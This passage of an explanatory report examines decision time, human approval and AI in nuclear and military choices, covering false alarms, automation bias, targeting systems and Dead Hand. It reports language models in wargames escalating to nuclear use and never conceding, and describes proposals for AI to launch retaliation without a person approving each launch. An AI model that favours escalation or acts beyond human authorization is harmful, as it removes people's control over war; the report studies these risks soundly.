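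Decisions to start or widen a war are much slower. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States took 26 days to begin bombing Afghanistan. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before he announced a blockade of Cuba. Theresa May cited the need for speed when she joined the 2018 strikes on Syria without a vote in parliament, but the strikes came a week after the chemical attack that prompted them. Leaders who expect to be attacked may have less time. Israel learned before dawn on October 6, 1973, that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and Prime Minister Golda Meir, who had only the morning to decide whether to strike first, chose not to.

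Even after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, the pressure to reply may build over hours or a few days, without any definite deadline, if the enemy has not launched a large attack on the United States. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) made this judgment in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered.

The war with Iran shows that a fast military can still have time to decide whether to start a war. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that AI significantly reduced the time American forces needed to select targets. But the United States and Israel chose the day of the attack, so the speed they wanted for the campaign would not have justified skipping a vote beforehand.

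| Decision | Rough time available | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block hostile network traffic | Fractions of a second | Speed of the attack |
| Shoot down a small drone | About a minute | Distance at which the crew detects it |
| Hit a missile while its engines burn | Three minutes, possibly under one | Length of the burn |
| Hit a warhead in space | About 15 minutes | Flight time |
| Launch land-based missiles on warning | 2 to 10 minutes for the president | Flight time and the choice to launch before impact |
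| Answer nuclear use in a regional war | Hours or a few days | Military and political pressure |
| Start or widen a conventional war | Usually days to months | Mostly the government's own plans |

### The president's share of half an hour

A Russian land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Wright and Fetter set out what American officials would do in that time. They also consider a weapon that would take about 20 minutes, entering a very low orbit and dropping out of it over the target. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their timetable.

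| Step | Ordinary missile (minutes after launch) | Low-orbit weapon | Could faster AI save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: satellites see the hot exhaust | 1 | 1 | Very little |
| Assessment: crews identify the missile and report how sure they are | 1–4 | 1–4 | Up to 3 minutes |
| Conference: officials reach the president and explain the options | 4–10 | 4–10 | A little, since people still have to answer the phone and talk |
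| Confirmation: radars detect the weapon | 10 | 15 | No, the weapon must first come into view |
| Decision | 10–17 | Part of the last 5 minutes | Only if earlier steps end sooner |
| Transmission and launch | After 17 | Part of the last 5 minutes | Very little |
| Impact | 30 | 20 | No |

The president thus has about seven minutes to decide how to respond to an ordinary missile attack. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best, while Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Reuters the president would have ten at most (The Japan Times, 2017).

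The estimates may disagree partly because they set aside different amounts of time for the launch itself. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, cites a 1975 report that found American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The president would therefore have to decide by minute 23. Allowing for a slow phone connection or an early warhead leaves less time to deliberate.

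Some published figures also wrongly combine two different deadlines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts two minutes for launching land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, and concludes that the earlier steps must fit into 18 to 28 minutes. Land-based missiles are in danger because the enemy knows where they are, but a submarine at sea can launch after the attack as well as before it, so the twelve minutes needn't be subtracted from the president's half hour.

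An attack by submarines would leave less time for a decision. In the 1960s, one American warning system gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a launch from a submarine off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Satellites have improved the warning, but the missile's flight time still limits it. A missile that took ten minutes to arrive would hit Washington just as the president finished hearing the options for responding.

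Hypersonic gliders shorten decision time less than their name suggests. Ordinary long-range warheads are already extremely fast, and a glider loses speed when it levels off in the atmosphere. Wright and Fetter calculate that a glider released from orbit would need more than 20 minutes to cover its full range of over 6,000 kilometers, so they consider it a poor choice for a surprise attack. A glider affects the timetable mainly at the confirmation step, because it flies low and can turn, so radars detect it late and crews can't be sure where it is going.

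Flatter flight paths save more time. A missile from the Russian base nearest to Washington would take about 30 minutes on a normal path, 21 on a flattened one and 18.5 through low orbit. Flatter paths also reduce the payload. On the low-orbit path, the missile could carry only 45% of its normal load, and part of that would be the rocket that brings the warhead down.

The most alarming case is a weapon that passes for a satellite until it leaves orbit, a few minutes before impact. Five such warheads, or ten to allow for failures, might be enough to strike the White House, the Pentagon and the main command posts. Wright and Fetter believe a country would try this only if it was convinced that an American nuclear strike was coming anyway. If a country did try it, no presidential approval process would be fast enough.

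### What people did during false alarms

By 1979 American officers assessed missile alarms in up to three conferences. In the first, duty officers at four command posts looked at the data. If a threat seemed possible, a second conference brought in senior commanders, and a third would have included the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counts 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 through June 1980 and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went to the senior commanders, and none reached the president.

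One of the four came on November 9, 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were coming, then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

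Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos. Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. Senior officers declared the alarm false in less than six minutes.

Other accounts are less reassuring. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown was answering for his own department, so his version calls for some caution.

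On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos in the messages that gave command posts the number of incoming missiles. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had decided the data were wrong because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

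Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and a command plane in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, while technicians were trying to reproduce the fault, the false data reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. The officers had judged the evidence correctly, but their checklists kept the alert going. Strategic Air Command then changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the crews.

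On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the report was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and ground radars later showed that none were coming. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

The alarm of January 25, 1995, went higher up the chain of command. Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and officers reportedly opened President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message hadn't reached the radar crew. After several minutes the operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

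In 1979, 1980 and 1983, an independent sensor could expose the error because there were no missiles to see. In 1995, a second sensor would only have confirmed that there was a rocket. People needed to know where it was going and why it had been launched, and to find out they had to wait or find the missing message. The Americans faced a similar problem in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and the track of one looked threatening enough for senior commanders to confer.

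All four alarms occurred in peacetime. Chambers and colleagues note that analysts consider the international situation when judging whether a warning is real. This helps in peacetime, but in a war it would make a false alarm more believable. The enemy might also have destroyed some of the sensors. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous in a period of serious tension. The record is therefore good evidence that trained people can catch an error in a few minutes, but weak evidence that they would do so during a war.

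### How launch on warning creates the deadline

The president has only minutes because the United States wants to be able to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. U.S. administrations adopted this policy in stages. In 1968 a Strategic Air Command history called firing on warning "the best military answer" to a possible Soviet submarine attack on missile silos. According to the National Security Archive, the option entered official war plans under Carter and Reagan, over the objections of some insiders.

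If the president waited, the United States could lose many of its land-based missiles, but it would still have its submarines at sea and any bombers that had taken off in time. Chambers and colleagues report that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* makes the same point in defense of the current system. This fairly corrects the idea that a warning forces the president to launch. But if the country does not need to launch on warning, the short deadline is also much less necessary than it seems.

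A better reason to hurry is that submarines that survive an attack are of little use if everyone who could give them an order is dead. A strike on the president and the command posts might therefore pressure a leader to act at once, even though the weapons are safe. The Soviet Perimeter system was one response to this fear. A country can also gain time by moving the president or a successor onto an aircraft during a crisis and by protecting the communications that carry orders. Wright and Fetter expect such measures to make a surprise attack on the leadership less attractive, because the attacker would still have to expect retaliation.

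Chambers and colleagues still want to keep the option of a quick launch. They argue that Russia would be less confident about attacking if American missiles might be launched before the warheads arrived. They also call a massive attack on American nuclear forces the least likely of the situations they studied. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to move away from prompt counterattack altogether. His proposal would give a president far more time than any improvement in software could, although a country with only a few missiles at known bases would have more to lose by waiting.

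### Does AI give time back or take it away?

AI can do little to speed up the steps between a launch and the president's decision. If it completed the assessment instantly, the president might have ten minutes instead of seven. But US doctrine allows a launch on warning only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack, and the radars still wouldn't detect it until minute 10. The president would spend the first three of those ten minutes deliberating about an unconfirmed attack.

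Greater accuracy could be more valuable. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to rule out false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that AI might reduce the risk of missing a real attack.

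These tools would work better on the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983 than on the Norwegian rocket, which was a real launch. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from understanding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context. Small error rates matter too, because almost every alarm is false. Software that correctly dismissed 99% of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 would still have got one or two wrong in 18 months.

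AI could save far more time before a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of signs that an enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons, so that officials can start developing options and consulting each other early. If software noticed unusual submarine departures or missile movements two days before a launch, a president could consult Congress as well as the generals.

Earlier warning can also create new deadlines. Chambers and colleagues give the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to move its missile launchers from their bases to hidden sites. An American president might then feel pressure to strike the launchers before they became harder to find.

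Several authors expect AI to shorten decision times overall. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that faster military decisions could lead to errors and leave leaders less time to calm a crisis over a hotline. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites the worry that shorter timelines could undermine the careful signaling on which nuclear stability depends. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) doubts that human control means much if people must rely on AI to keep up. These concerns are reasonable, but none of these publications estimates how many minutes a leader would lose, and better enemy software won't change a missile's flight time.

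In *The Politics of Speed*, Marwala (2026) fears that control over peace and war may pass from elected officials to machines. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* proposes giving AI the tasks that depend on speed, under human direction, and leaving judgment and responsibility to people. This division works well for blocking cyberattacks and shooting down drones, but less well for an interceptor that might destroy another country's satellite launch, because that action needs both speed and judgment.

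AI could also reduce decision time by making it harder to hide nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-based intelligence may help locate missiles and submarines, which would make every nuclear power more afraid of losing its forces in a first strike. In November 2026 Wright and Fetter still described American submarines as patrolling undetected. If those submarines could be found, a president might lose the ability to retaliate by waiting, and would therefore have a much stronger reason to launch on warning.

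## Do approvers judge for themselves when an AI advises them?

A person with plenty of time can still approve an action without judging it for themselves. In the spring of 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because US intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. They called off the operation after officials discovered that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN broke the story, citing four anonymous sources. One of them, quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The analyst worked at US Special Operations Command, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026).

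The case of the Chinese ship is partly encouraging, since people with the authority to stop the operation did so. But whoever passed on the analyst's report and whoever ordered the preparations had already missed the mistake, and they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in their information, and calls for reviews that cover conventional sensors and intelligence as well as nuclear command systems. The case is a good argument for such a broad review, because the chatbot was not connected to any weapon.

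### When people trust the machine

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, long before today's AI. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. In a follow-up experiment, two-person crews were as prone to these mistakes as people working alone.

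Such trust proved deadly with the Patriot air-defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew, who thought it was coming for them, had about a minute to decide. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the plane for a ballistic missile.

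Automation bias was only part of the problem. British investigators found that the software's definition of a radar-seeking missile was too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew lacked communications equipment that would have told them more about the surrounding air traffic. The crew's training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Even a skeptical officer would have had few ways to check the classification within a minute. Because a human approved the shot, the arrangement would have met most definitions of a human in the loop.

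In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, defer to AI on a similar task. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy, and could change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew the most were better balanced. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make a ratifier more likely to trust it too much.

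The participants were civilians with nothing at stake, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and more realistic about what AI can do. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The finding is a good reason not to assume that officers will approve whatever an AI recommends.

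The study doesn't show how officers would behave as part of a large organization. It attributes some of the risk to senior commanders' decisions rather than individual operators' bias, and suggests experiments with teams. An officer with excellent judgment has no time to use it if a commander demands an approval every 30 seconds.

### Too many approvals, too little context

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the six intelligence officers the magazine interviewed described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew from an earlier check that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to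 examine each target independently.

Careful review is possible but takes many people. The United States selected 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and spending an hour on each would have required at least 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Paying them would have cost little compared with the rest of the campaign, so a shortage of reviewers is partly a choice.

Reviewers also need the right information. The investigation of the strike on the girls' school in Minab found that people had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that some military computer systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting. Someone had apparently recognized the building as a school, but the people who needed to know did not find out. Better software might have alerted them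 to the note, so removing AI would not necessarily make approval more meaningful.

A system is harder to check when it also supplies the evidence about its own performance. Defense One (2026) describes the core functions of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, as generating targets, matching weapons to them, and assessing the damage afterwards. An officer who relied on Maven for all three might never learn that a target had been a mistake, and so would have little reason to be more suspicious of the next one.

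### What would the AI recommend?

A ratifier who defers to an AI in effect hands it part of the decision, so it matters whether the AI tends to favor escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

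On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
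|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column overstates how reckless GPT-5.2 was. Payne included a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents and unauthorized actions. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from this rule, although the model had already chosen very aggressive actions on those turns. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes the rule because accidents could only make a conflict worse.

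The accident rule does not explain why the models never made a concession. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them on any turn, even when it was losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. This is worrying in an adviser because a ratifier often prevents a war by accepting a tolerable settlement. If the AI treats every concession as a defeat, it may leave that settlement off the list of options it prepares.

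Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more dangerous. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, but the scenarios also differed, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Just before one of the accidental all-out wars, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". A ratifier who read only that description might have thought the plan was fairly restrained.

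Only AI models played these games, so the results don't show whether people would have been more cautious under the same rules. The models were also told to act as leaders in a contest with winners and losers, which differs from a real adviser's job. Payne does cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing AI as an adviser. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising, sometimes added sentences about threats to that country's survival, and asked each model every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

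In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These rates seem far lower than Payne's partly because he counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games, if the turns were independent. Payne's models used them in at least 64% of games. The rest of the gap may be due to the competitive setting, the growing violence within each game, or differences between the models.

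The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, even though the runs differed just in the order of the options. An official who asks once could therefore receive firm advice to threaten force without learning that the same model might advise restraint if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences about national survival led three models to choose nuclear options more often.

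This sensitivity to wording can also make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran an earlier wargame in which models had tended to escalate, sometimes to nuclear use. In their version, one small model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and each action received an escalation score, from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear ones.

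Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, reduced the average score by 48% at the lowest setting. With the original temperature restored, telling the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57%, and the model took no nuclear actions in any of the ten runs. Telling it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary reduced the score by 28%, while giving it a short summary of research on escalation made little difference.

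Elbaum and Panter's results are better evidence for using language models carefully in national security than for their conclusion that calls to restrict the models are premature. The researchers tested only one model and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so the calmer advice may not have been better. If fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, different words could presumably raise it. A ratifier would need to know what instructions the adviser's staff had given the model, and few approval procedures would reveal them.

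All the models in these studies are now out of date. Newer models may be more cautious or more stable, but these studies can't show whether they are. The studies are more useful for deciding what to test before an official relies on any model: how often its answer changes, how it responds to a deadline, and whether it ever suggests a concession.

### Numbers too large to feel

Even with accurate advice and a sensible list of options, a ratifier may not grasp what a war would do. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin describe psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims and their concern sometimes even weakens as the number grows. A leader can know that a strike would kill a million people and still react to the deaths mostly as a statistic.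 Slovic and Lin fear that AI will worsen this numbing by sending leaders warnings and images faster than they can take them in.

Their main evidence is an experiment with 2,957 Americans, reported in full in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026). In a version of Sagan and Valentino's imaginary war with Iran, participants chose between continuing the ground war and launching a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% of the half given that version preferred it. Among the other half, for whom it would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it, so twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only four percentage points.

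Psychic numbing is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. Each participant saw one death toll and had nothing to compare it with. Some may also have felt that the exact number of deaths hardly matters morally once a country drops a nuclear weapon on a city. When Slovic and colleagues later offered everyone both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to about 5%, so people could tell the difference once they had a comparison.

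Among participants who had first seen only the larger strike, adding the smaller one also raised total support for using a nuclear weapon, from 27.6% to 40%. Many now considered killing 100,000 people the humane choice, and one participant called it "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had seen the smaller strike first, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6% to 32.2%.

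Both groups ended up with the same three choices, but support for nuclear use was about eight points higher in the group that had started with the worse strike. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the order of the options probably caused the difference. A human or AI adviser could use this effect to push a ratifier toward a strike without saying anything false. Slovic and Lin worry that a Pentagon review, which aims to give the president more nuclear options, could make some of those options look moderate by comparison.

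### Making approval mean something

The approval rate alone is a poor measure of whether ratifiers are doing their job. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Someone who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%. A reviewer who catches 40 of the errors and mistakenly rejects 20 sound recommendations has a rate of 94%. The rates differ by only six percentage points, but the first person lets through five times as many errors. To detect this, an investigator would have to find out which recommendations were wrong, which may be impossible for a war that never happened.

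Exercises are a better test because the organizers know the right answers. They can include some convincing but false AI recommendations and count how many the ratifier rejects. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray displays. For nuclear warning, errors should be planted only in exercises that are well separated from live systems, because a simulated attack on a live display caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979.

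Ratifiers could also read the underlying evidence and write down how likely an attack seems before they see the AI's recommendation. If the AI's estimate then changes their mind, they should have to explain why. In a 2021 experiment on planning meals, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the program made them decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Participants liked these versions of the program least, so busy officials might press to have such steps removed.

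An independent source of evidence is probably the most useful addition when there is time to consult one. If two systems each raise a false alarm once in 100 cases, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together only once in 10,000 cases. If the second system repeats the first one's data, both will be wrong together once in 100. Several reports based on one chatbot's mistake would agree perfectly. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* discusses how new technology could worsen the illusion of validity (unjustified confidence in one's own judgment) in nuclear decisions. Every claim in a request for approval should therefore carry a record of where it came from, including any AI that produced or summarized it. Such a record might have exposed the error about the Chinese ship earlier.

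Training may help, but the evidence is mixed. The experiment at the US Military Academy and the nine-country survey suggest that people who understand AI well use it better, although neither proves that a course would help. Skitka and colleagues found that warning students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the machine had missed. A later experiment found no benefit from such training for professional aircrews. Practice with realistic failures seems more promising than a lecture about bias, and the Patriot accidents suggest that crews need to rehearse holding fire as well as firing.

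Slovic and colleagues recommend mandatory dissent, time to deliberate and at least one genuine non-nuclear option in every set of choices, but they did not test these measures. Dissent is likely to work best if the dissenter can see the raw evidence and has a job that does not depend on the leader's approval. Asking a second AI model to argue the other side takes little effort and could raise an overlooked option, but similar training may have given both models the same blind spots.

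A required statement of expected losses, meant to make ratifiers face what they are approving, could push them toward escalation if it listed only their own country's military losses. Slovic and colleagues varied how many Americans participants were told would die if the ground war continued. Support for the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8% when the researchers mentioned no American deaths to 50% when the figure was 40,000. Even when the figure was 100, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike.

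A better statement would estimate civilian and military deaths on every side for each option, including a settlement or no action, and would cover how the enemy might respond. Someone other than the team or system recommending the attack should prepare the statement, and should give a range wherever a single number would be falsely precise. Ratifiers could also decide whether to use a nuclear weapon at all before seeing a choice of targets. That might prevent a smaller massacre from looking acceptable beside a larger one, though nobody has yet tested it on people with the authority to approve a strike.

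## Does requiring human approval weaken deterrence?

A threat prevents an attack only if the adversary believes the other side might carry it out. When a person must approve retaliation, an attacker can gamble that the person will lose their nerve or decide that killing millions of foreigners can no longer save anyone. The more freedom that person has to refuse, the more an attacker may hope for a refusal. Automatic retaliation removes that hope, so some strategists think requiring human approval could make war more likely.

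How much a human approval requirement weakens deterrence depends on the severity of the threatened punishment. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if its victim did nothing and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated with nuclear weapons. The attacker should expect to lose if the chance of retaliation is above about 1%, so even a ratifier who would refuse nine times out of ten is enough to deter it. If retaliation would make the attacker lose only 15, the chance has to be above 40%, and the same ratifier would not deter it. Leaders don't calculate this neatly, and a desperate one may ignore a small risk. Still, doubts about the ratifier should weaken threats of limited force more than threats of nuclear retaliation.

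### Schelling's steering wheel

In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a state can gain by giving up its freedom to choose. In a game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. A nuclear crisis is similar because each side wants the other to back down but neither wants war.

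Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would start a war by itself under certain conditions. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) quotes Schelling's reasoning that the more automatic the box is, the less reason an enemy has to "test my intentions in a war of nerves". In one version, the box has some chance of starting a war each day until the enemy gives in.

Schelling thought, however, that threats could be credible without a machine to carry them out. He compared nuclear rivals to two climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip. He also pointed out that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city, but its destruction would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war. A garrison like this leaves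 the decision with the person who must approve escalation, while giving them a strong reason to approve it.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to building the black box. In the 1980s it deployed Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, which could pass launch authority to duty officers if a nuclear attack cut off the leadership. Perimeter used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

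According to a Daily Kos account (2009), three or four officers staffed Dead Hand from a buried concrete globe near Moscow, and the Soviets drew up plans for a version without them but decided it was too risky. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s and later expressed grave doubts about the systems he had helped to perfect, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). If the officers were free to choose, an American planner could have hoped they would refuse to launch, even with Dead Hand in place.

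Experts disagree about how much the officers had to decide. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a small team that only carried out mechanical steps while the rest of the system ran automatically. In a 1984 exercise, a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket, which flew within range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of them. Blair wrote that in a real war, such rockets could launch missiles across the country without any action by local crews.

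The Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig replies that launching missiles remotely is different from deciding to launch them. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006), he describes Perimeter as a backup way to transmit orders, with no automatic response. He cites a 1985 memo in which Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official in charge of military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. Belyakov was in a good position to know whether such a system already existed, and his complaint would make little sense if it did. However, *The Dead Hand* (2009), a blog post about declassified interviews with former Soviet officials, reports that the interviews raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, though some officials doubted whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

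Supporters of human control might welcome another purpose of Perimeter, which was to give Soviet leaders time to confirm an attack. If radar showed something ominous but unclear, they could switch the system on and wait, since explosions at home are much easier to confirm than distant launches (Thompson, 2009). Thompson concluded that the Soviets had built the system partly "to deter themselves" (quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine*, 2009). But the system also created a new danger. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand among three main ways that the United States and Russia could stumble into nuclear war.

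### The call for an American version

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might soon leave a president too little time to respond, perhaps six minutes at most. Under its proposal, the president would decide beforehand how to answer different kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the launch.

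Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this would go further than Perimeter, because the software itself would assess the incoming threat. The president would in effect grant a standing authorization, and nobody would approve the particular launch. Lowther and McGiffin presented AI as one of four options. The others were building forces better able to survive a surprise attack, striking first when intelligence showed an imminent attack, and placing missiles close enough to adversaries to leave them equally little time, a threat that might push them toward arms control. They conceded that AI often fails and said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever option the country chose.

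Jacquelyn Schneider runs war games in which players fear losing control of their nuclear forces. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that players surprisingly often wanted to let algorithms decide whether to launch. The games are short and stressful, and players rarely explained how their system would work, so this is better evidence that people are tempted to delegate the decision than that they favor it after careful thought.

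### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether removing human control makes a nuclear threat more effective. Participants in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power and the war in Ukraine over. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain would be obliged to help defend it. Participants first read a vague warning in which Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

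They then read a more explicit version. In it, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

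Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two nuclear threats.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 members of the public did the same, but without the sentences about who would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, and the milder wording made for a harder test.
- In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both nuclear threats, in random order and with the milder wording.

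In the first experiment, automation raised the estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by 12.3 percentage points. The share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% still supported using missiles or aircraft, whichever nuclear threat they had read. In the second experiment, automation again made the threat more believable, but Schwartz and Horowitz found no statistically significant effect on willingness to back down.

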